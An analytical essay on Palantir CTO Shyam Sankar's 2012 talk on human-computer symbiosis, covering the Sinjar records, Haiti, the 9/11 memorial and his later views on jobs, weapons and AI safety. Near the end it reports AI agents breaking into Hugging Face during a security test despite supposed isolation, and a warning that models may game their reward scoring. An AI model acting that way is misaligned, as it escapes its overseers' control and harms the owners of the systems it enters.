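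The Combating Terrorism Center could not tell why. The files contain no arrivals for March or April 2007, either because the smuggling network had broken down or because somebody lost the papers, so they don't show what happened in the weeks after the speech. Al-Libi had also appealed to fighters everywhere, but recorded arrivals from other countries did not rise in the same way, with 102 in the first period and 60 in the shorter second one. The centre mentions two other possible causes. Al-Libi's organisation was drawing closer to al-Qaeda that year, and local leaders in north-eastern Libya may have encouraged their followers to go.

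### Smugglers and software

Sankar thought the cleverest result came from "flipping the data on its head" to study the Syrians who moved the fighters to the border. He described them as mercenaries who charged Saudis much more than Libyans. The second report records 46 payments by Saudis, averaging $2,535, and payments by only five Libyans. One Saudi paid $34,584, and without him the average falls to about $1,820. Saudi donors to al-Qaeda itself also gave far more than Libyan donors, an average of $1,088 compared with $130, so the Saudis may simply have been carrying more money.

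The Combating Terrorism Center's summary of the first report supports the general claim that al-Qaeda relied on smugglers and criminals. But not all of them were motivated by money. One coordinator, known as Abu Abdullah, arranged the journeys of 30 fighters and took payments from only two.

Sankar suggested that al-Qaeda might disrupt this network if it knew that the smugglers were cheating its recruits. But al-Qaeda had collected the evidence itself. According to Felter and Fishman, it used forms to ask fighters how much their Syrian coordinators had demanded and how they rated the experience. Al-Qaeda seems to have distrusted its smugglers and used them anyway. The centre proposed that governments try to buy the smugglers' cooperation, but warned that a direct bounty would tempt smugglers to pass off innocent travellers as jihadis.

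Palantir's software did contribute to this part of the work. Felter and Fishman had found the network hard to map because the translated forms spelled the same names differently. For the second report, the Combating Terrorism Center used Palantir to match many of the variants, and found that 53 of 95 named coordinators had taken money. People still had to settle doubtful cases. The translations recorded payments to Abu-Umar 15 times, to Abu-Omar seven times and to Abu Umar al-Tunisi five times. The centre's translators checked the Arabic and concluded that all three names very probably referred to the same man.

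The Libyan findings needed much less. They were already in the first report, which mentions unnamed network-analysis software only for a sketch of the smugglers. Once somebody had translated the forms and typed them into a spreadsheet, counting nationalities was easy. Sankar's claim that "humans, PDFs and tenacity alone" could not have produced meaningful results in time is therefore more convincing for the smuggling network than for the Libyans. A current language model could translate the forms, match the names and suggest explanations for the surge, but it could not recover the missing arrivals.

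Al-Qaeda's successor in Iraq, Islamic State, later changed its behaviour, as Sankar said adversaries do. *Then and Now* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016) compared the Sinjar files with 4,119 Islamic State forms from 2011 to 2014. The share of recruits who chose some kind of suicide role had fallen from 55 per cent to about 12 per cent, probably in part because the group now held territory and needed people to defend and govern it. Its form had also grown from 13 fields to 23, with a new field for who could vouch for the recruit. An analyst who still relied on the Sinjar percentages would have been as wrong as a program trained on them.

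### Forty hours in Haiti

After the earthquake of January 2010, many of Haiti's crowded camps had standing water even in the dry season. Relief workers needed to know which camps would flood, when, and how many people lived in them. According to Sankar, the building of the one institution with detailed knowledge of the flood plains had collapsed with its leaders inside. The US Army had good data for only a small part of the country, and nobody had combined the other useful sources, which included a 2006 conference on environmental risk. He said a better process let three people do "a task for 40 people over three months" in 40 hours.

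With a 40-hour week, the work would fall from about 20,800 hours to 120, a factor of more than 170. The claim seems to rest on Sankar's word alone. He did not name the three people, their organisation or whoever estimated the alternative, and he gave no sign that 40 people had ever done the job by the slower method. Fortune describes Palantir and its clients as generally tight-lipped, which makes such a claim hard to check from outside.

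The saving would also depend on how much work others had already done. O'Brien (2016) describes how the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency set up a crisis team within hours of the earthquake and modelled flood and landslide risk to help site the camps. The Pacific Disaster Center reports in *Information Support for Haiti* that its maps also helped responders find more suitable sites. If the three people used such data, a fair comparison would include the hours spent preparing it.

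Software for combining such data quite plausibly saved a lot of time. But the purpose was to move people out of danger, and Sankar did not say how many camps moved as a result. The National Academies report that more than 500 tent camps remained in the Port-au-Prince area three years after the earthquake. The priorities may still have been right, since relocating a camp also takes land and money.

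A later case is easier to assess because the user published an account of how it used the software. After Hurricane Sandy struck the eastern United States in 2012, the aid group Direct Relief used Palantir's software to combine data on weather, pharmacies, electrical power and health and work out how the storm was affecting poor and vulnerable areas. Direct Relief's *Improving Disaster Response through Information Analysis with Palantir* (2013) is a satisfied user's account and does not test the software against other methods.

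### The names on the memorial

The 9/11 memorial in New York places victims' names beside those of their relatives, friends and colleagues. Sankar said there were 3,500 victims and 1,800 requests for particular neighbours. The memorial bears 2,983 names, including those of six people who died in the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and the number of requests is usually put at about 1,200. Even with these smaller numbers, arranging the names is difficult because the requests interact. If one name must be beside five others, and each of those has other requested neighbours, the designers have to place the whole cluster together. The names also differ in length and must fit on panels of a fixed size, so a move that satisfies one family can separate two other names.

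Early press reports gave an algorithm from the design firm Local Projects full credit for the arrangement. Sankar corrected them, explaining that the computer evaluated millions of possible layouts and kept track of the relationships and measurements, while people used the resulting framework to design the final arrangement. This division of work makes sense because a program can count how many requests a layout satisfies, but in 2012 it had no good way to assess whether a panel looked right.

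Current AI models can assess images, so the designers' part may no longer need a person. But better software would not have replaced the families' part, because only they could say whom the dead had been close to.

### Privacy when searching becomes easy

Before he turned to Sinjar and Haiti, Sankar acknowledged that combining data from very different sources has "terrifying privacy and civil liberties implications" for some people, while others expect it to bring greater protection. He called privacy and civil liberties fundamentally important but proposed no safeguards.

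The worry about privacy follows from Sankar's advice to remove friction. An investigator who has to request files from five agencies and compare them by hand can look into only a few people. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in January 2012 in *United States v. Jones*, a US Supreme Court case about GPS tracking. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because watching somebody for long was costly and so rare. Software that makes searching easy removes this protection, which laws or technical limits would then have to replace. There is also some basis for the more hopeful view, since a shared system can restrict who opens a record and log every search.

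Critics of Palantir have concentrated on immigration enforcement. *The War Against Immigrants* (2019), by the campaign group Mijente, placed the company at the centre of operations by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Ithildin's *Palantir Technologies* is a more recent, unsigned dossier that cites contract records and press reports. It puts Palantir's ICE contracts since 2013 at no less than $287 million, and describes a mapping application that assigns confidence scores to the current addresses of people the agency wants to deport. Drone Wars' *The Datafication of War* (2026) examines both the company's work for governments at war and its place in British institutions.

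Palantir has answered a related criticism with an argument much like the talk's. Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have described police use of its Gotham software as predictive policing. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, replies that Gotham is an analytical tool that requires human judgement and does not forecast crime by itself. If he is right, a machine does not decide who is a suspect, but the objection to the search remains, because an officer with excellent judgement can still look into far more people than paper files would allow. Human judgement is also a weaker safeguard when the software supplies a score, because the officer has to know when to doubt it. The people who judged hotel reviews alongside an AI often did not know when to doubt its answers.

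## How the argument carries into Sankar's views on AI

Karp's defence of Gotham repeats an idea that people at Palantir held before Sankar presented it at TED. Joe Lonsdale, one of the company's founders, gave a speech on "man-machine symbiosis" in 2010. In *Why we built Palantir*, he recalls using the example of a pandemic, in which nobody can automate the fight against a virus but software can help health workers trace infections and map supplies of protective equipment. Sankar has since applied the idea to language models, factory work, weapons and warnings of human extinction. He mentioned neither the talk nor Licklider in his 2023 written testimony to the US Senate or in his 2026 op-ed on jobs, so the links drawn here between those statements and the talk are inferences.

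### From analysts to agents

The argument carries over most plainly into *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023), from April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Sankar wrote that the best technology "must augment rather than replace human intelligence". He complained that the military made most of its decisions from scattered slides, emails and documents, and that even a simple review of past decisions took tedious work. Licklider had made much the same complaint about his own working day. Sankar also doubted that a clever machine would help much unless the armed forces connected it to their data, kept testing it and recorded what it did.

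In a Stratechery interview the same year, *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, he was more exact about what a language model changes. He said it does not replace the human but "replaces what the human was doing when they were using your software." But in 2012 that activity was most of the partnership. An analyst searched, noticed something odd, formed a hypothesis and searched again. In the new version, an employee pastes in an email about a disrupted distribution centre, and the system finds the affected orders and works through ways of reallocating the stock. Sankar expected AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to produce "a set of scenarios for a human to evaluate". The person still sets the goal and judges the result, but the machine now proposes many of the options.

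TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Sankar was arguing that AI models had become commodities and that the value lay in tools for deploying agents safely. This resembles the talk's claim about friction, except that he now ranked the software around a model above the model.

His view of exceptions changed more. Buteau's *Lessons from Shyam Sankar* quotes him as saying in another interview that automation is limited by "edge cases", the rare situations a system handles badly, and that the tools that capture and learn from them fastest will win. Licklider had left such cases to people. People still handle them in Sankar's account, but the software now learns from each one. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of commercial business, made the related point to Stratechery that every decision a customer records, together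 with its context, becomes training data. If this works well, the partnership will steadily need people less, which would gradually bring Licklider's interim to an end.

### The worker in the Iron Man suit

In public, Sankar makes a simpler case about jobs. Parks and O'Brien (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar*, report that he advises people who fear being replaced by AI to think of it as an "Iron Man suit", the powered armour of the comic-book hero. He told Fox News that the public was too enamoured of AI as a "concept" and should see it as a tool. He pointed out that Galileo made discoveries with the telescope but did not invent it, and argued that the people worth hearing on AI are those who use it at work.

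The comparisons to a telescope and a suit of armour fit Licklider's "mechanically extended man" better than they fit symbiosis. The agents Sankar described in 2023 suggest what to do next, which neither a telescope nor a suit of armour does.

Sankar's evidence comes from individual workplaces. One is a wire factory where the expert at running the plant is a former Navy man without special credentials. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar* (del Guidice and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had improved yields there by 50 per cent and reduced machine downtime by 20 per cent. He also says that intensive-care nurses spend less time on data and more with patients. In Fox Business' *AI fuels blue-collar productivity boom across manufacturing*, he described a manufacturer whose production planning improved so much that it could afford a third shift. He also said that the battery maker Panasonic Energy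 used AI to prepare former casino workers in three months for a job that normally takes about three years to learn. All these examples are Sankar's own account. He did not name the wire factory or say who had measured its gains, and he gave no figure for the nurses' time.

Sankar claimed far more in *The American people are being lied to about AI*, an op-ed of February 2026. He called it the "real promise" of AI to make the American worker 50 times more productive, and in the next sentence he called this reality. The wire factory's gains were far smaller. If its machines had been idle for a fifth of the time, cutting that idle time by 20 per cent would add 5 per cent to their running time. With yields up by half as well, the factory would produce about 1.6 times as much. A worker who was 50 times more productive would finish a 40-hour week's work in 48 minutes. For that, software would have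 to do 98 per cent of the work, which is hard to distinguish from replacing the worker. It is also well above the 85 per cent of his thinking time that Licklider spent on preparation.

Palantir sells software to manufacturers and the US armed forces, so Sankar has a commercial interest in these views, as he did in the talk. That does not prove him wrong, but independent measurements would help test his claims.

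Whether higher productivity creates jobs depends on how much more a company can sell. If each worker produces 60 per cent more, the company must raise output by 60 per cent to keep them all employed. In the case of the third shift, better planning made hiring profitable. Sankar concludes from such cases that AI creates jobs overall, but a factory can also grow by taking orders from rivals, who then lay people off. He partly wants this, since he hopes to bring work back from China, but the jobs gained in one country would then be lost in another.

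His own programme would also remove some American jobs. He expects AI to make coordination easier, so that companies can flatten their hierarchies, and in the op-ed he called every layer of process that gets in a front-line worker's way "deadweight to be destroyed". Nurses and machinists could do well while large numbers of administrators who work in those layers lost their jobs, and nearly all of Sankar's examples are front-line workers.

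In June 2026 Karp warned that AI would dislocate workers, and according to a Fortune headline, he thinks only trade workers and neurodivergent people will succeed in the AI era. He and Sankar agree about the trades, but Karp is more willing to say that others will suffer.

Senator Bernie Sanders expects AI and robotics to eliminate millions of jobs. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he describes his bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until strong safeguards exist, and calls for a shorter working week with no loss of pay. Sankar agrees with him on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. He too wants workers to share in the gains, through pay and equity, and he blames policy choices since the 1970s for breaking the link between output and wages, but he proposed no measure to restore it. In an earlier essay, which Buteau quotes,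 he wrote that technology had led to "winner-take-most" outcomes and made the very best people much more valuable. The Panasonic case shows one way workers could lose out. An employer can replace a technician who needs three months' training more easily than one who needs three years', which weakens the more replaceable technician's claim to higher pay.

Lonsdale's remark that people have a "comparative advantage" in creativity and judgement contains a better argument for lasting jobs. In economics the phrase means that people can be worth employing even if a machine is better at everything, so the argument does not depend, as the talk's does, on machines being bad at something. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 reports or make ten inspections, and a person can draft one report or make five inspections. Using the machine for ten inspections means giving up 100 reports, while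 using people means giving up two. The company should therefore leave inspections to people for as long as machine time is scarce. The argument weakens as computing becomes cheap, and it does not guarantee that the inspectors will earn a living wage.

### China, weapons and human approval

Sankar also sees the productivity of American workers as a matter of national security. He says that manufacturing productivity grows by 6 per cent a year in China and 0.4 per cent in the United States, and calls AI the American "slingshot". He told del Guidice and O'Brien that China had spent 50 years planning to undermine American prosperity, and that the plan did not include AI. But at an earlier hearing where Sankar also testified, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had said that China's national strategy explicitly aimed to make it the world's primary centre of AI innovation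 by 2030 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Sankar developed the industrial side of this case in his book *Mobilize* (2026), subtitled "How to Reboot the American Industrial Base and Stop World War III" (Hudson Institute, *Shyam Sankar*). He has argued elsewhere that the purpose of mobilising is to prevent a war, and that productivity deters an enemy better than stockpiles of weapons. Sankar also has a commission in the US Army (Torenberg, *Inside Palantir*, 2026). He now describes much higher stakes than in the talk, whose gravest examples were terrorism and natural disaster. Asked in the Senate what kept him up at night, he said he believed that national survival depended on adopting AI.

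Sankar has committed to less human control over weapons than the word "augment" suggests. At the hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that munitions in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan had picked their own targets without any human order. Josh Lospinoso, the head of a defence technology company, replied that other countries would build autonomous weapons, and that the United States had to keep investing in such research while developing norms for their use. Sankar answered, "I concur with that." In his written statement, he asks for an audit trail and respect for international humanitarian law, but does not require a person to approve each strike.

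If an officer approves each decision by choosing among ten plans from a machine, people still do some of the jobs that the talk reserved for them. The officer judges the plans, and someone above him has presumably set the goal. But the machine has formed the hypotheses and applied some criteria in deciding which ten plans to show. If the best plan is an eleventh, the officer will find it only if he has the time and knowledge to think about the problem himself. If he has only a few seconds for each decision, he keeps little of what Sankar valued in the analyst.

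An officer's approval can still be worth having, for a reason the talk did not give. Suppose a machine proposes 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound and ten would hit the wrong people. The officer rejects five of the bad proposals and, by mistake, five of the good ones. Together they have made 90 correct decisions, the same number as the machine would have made alone, but the officer has halved the number of wrongful strikes. An experiment that counted only correct answers would show no benefit from including him, yet he is useful because hitting the wrong people is much worse than rejecting a sound strike. This works only if he can recognise some of the bad proposals. If he approves everything, he prevents no wrongful strikes and only gives people someone to blame for them.

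Requiring a human decision as a brake on AI also adds friction. Licklider's commander had to wait a week for the computer, but in a fast exchange of drones and missiles the commander would cause the delay. Sankar told the Senate that AI was valuable because it gave commanders greater speed as well as greater confidence, and both he and Rounds feared falling behind countries that might not wait. By the talk's principle, the human decision would be the next delay to remove. A rule that keeps a person in the decision therefore has to be justified by law or morality, and a country that adopts it must accept that it may sometimes be slower.

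### From Minsky to the effective altruists

In 2012, Sankar was arguing against the followers of Minsky, who hoped to build machines that think alone. His opponents now are mainly people who fear that somebody will succeed. He rejects a premise both groups share, that AI could become an independent power. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, quotes his claim on CBS that October that many people in Silicon Valley have filled a "god-shaped hole" with "the machine God of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most things people can. Sankar also said, without naming anyone, that AI researchers had taken up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer, and he called the mood a "mass psychosis". In the 2012 talk, he had disagreed with Minsky without calling anyone irrational.

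His position on regulation was milder in 2023. At a hearing that year he opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development, asking what would be different after "five months and 29 days", but he also said he would "welcome a regulatory approach" and wanted the government to attack its own systems to find their weaknesses. By February 2026 he was dismissing "AI governance" committees inside companies as a way to slow things down. His emphasis had changed, though the two positions are compatible, since a person can want rules for military AI and dislike corporate committees.

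His fiercest attack followed a series of resignations. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people building AI genuinely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind also left. One of them, Josh Engels, saw a serious risk that current systems did not do what people want reliably enough to improve themselves safely. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) blamed effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by measured benefit. He called it the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to impose it. *'Attempted Coup': Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his charge in its headline as an attempted coup. *Palantir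 CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has also dismissed doomerism as science fiction.

Part of this is a serious political objection, that a few wealthy donors and technical experts should not decide privately how everybody else may use an important technology. But the objection is to how people decide, and the opposite camp makes it too. Sanders wants his moratorium because he thinks "a handful of multi-billionaires" are deciding now, and he says a delay would let democracy catch up. A law restricting AI would hardly be a coup if Congress passed it, because voters could replace the members who voted for it.

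The rest of the attack concerns motives, and Sankar has given several. He told Fox Business that talk of mass unemployment and the end of humanity was a "propaganda schtick" to make the technology sound powerful. In September he blamed an ideology, and in October a substitute for religion. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, reports another theory from Karp, who believes AI companies want the government to cap their liability for harm their models cause. Different people may well have different motives. Coxon, for one, says he resigned before his Anthropic shares vested, which does not fit a plan to attract investors. People with any of these motives could still be right about whether engineers can control these systems.

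Sankar has not rejected the companies whose researchers he mocks. In *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sankar confirmed Palantir was still working with Anthropic. He thinks highly of such companies' products, though he has a low opinion of what some of their staff believe about them.

Sankar's main argument that does not depend on motives is about human agency. AI "cannot decide to oppress us", he wrote in the op-ed. People will build tools that protect civil liberties or tools that erode them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the future as fixed, whether they expect paradise or ruin, but a weaker one to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes his warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that when developers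 reward a model for high scores, hoping that it will learn to help people, it may learn to game the scoring instead. Every step in this scenario begins with a human decision, but people may not get what they chose.

### Tools that work for hours alone

AI agents are the best test of the "tool" picture, because a person can leave them to work alone. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23 per cent. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

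These figures give Sankar some support. People chose the tasks, and the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour ones, so somebody had to notice and deal with the failures. But the successes don't fit the Iron Man comparison well. His armour moves when he moves, whereas an agent may make hundreds of small choices between one human instruction and the next. The person directs at the start and judges at the end, and the work in between, which Licklider wanted to be clerical, now includes much of what he would have called thinking.

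AI agents can also do things nobody asked for. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Nobody chose the break-in, and Sankar's account of AI as something people wield doesn't cover acts like it. He could still fairly say that human choices lay behind it, since people built the agents and set up the test.

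Sankar's most useful answer in his own words predates the incident. In 2023 he told Stratechery that a company using agents must decide which parts of its operations to trust them with, under what circumstances, and how it will know when an agent has reached its guardrails. He added that trust had to come from experience and "can't come out of the lab". This practical advice treats an agent more like a new employee than a telescope. It also assumes that the guardrails hold while people are still learning how far to trust the agents, but OpenAI had believed that its agents were isolated.
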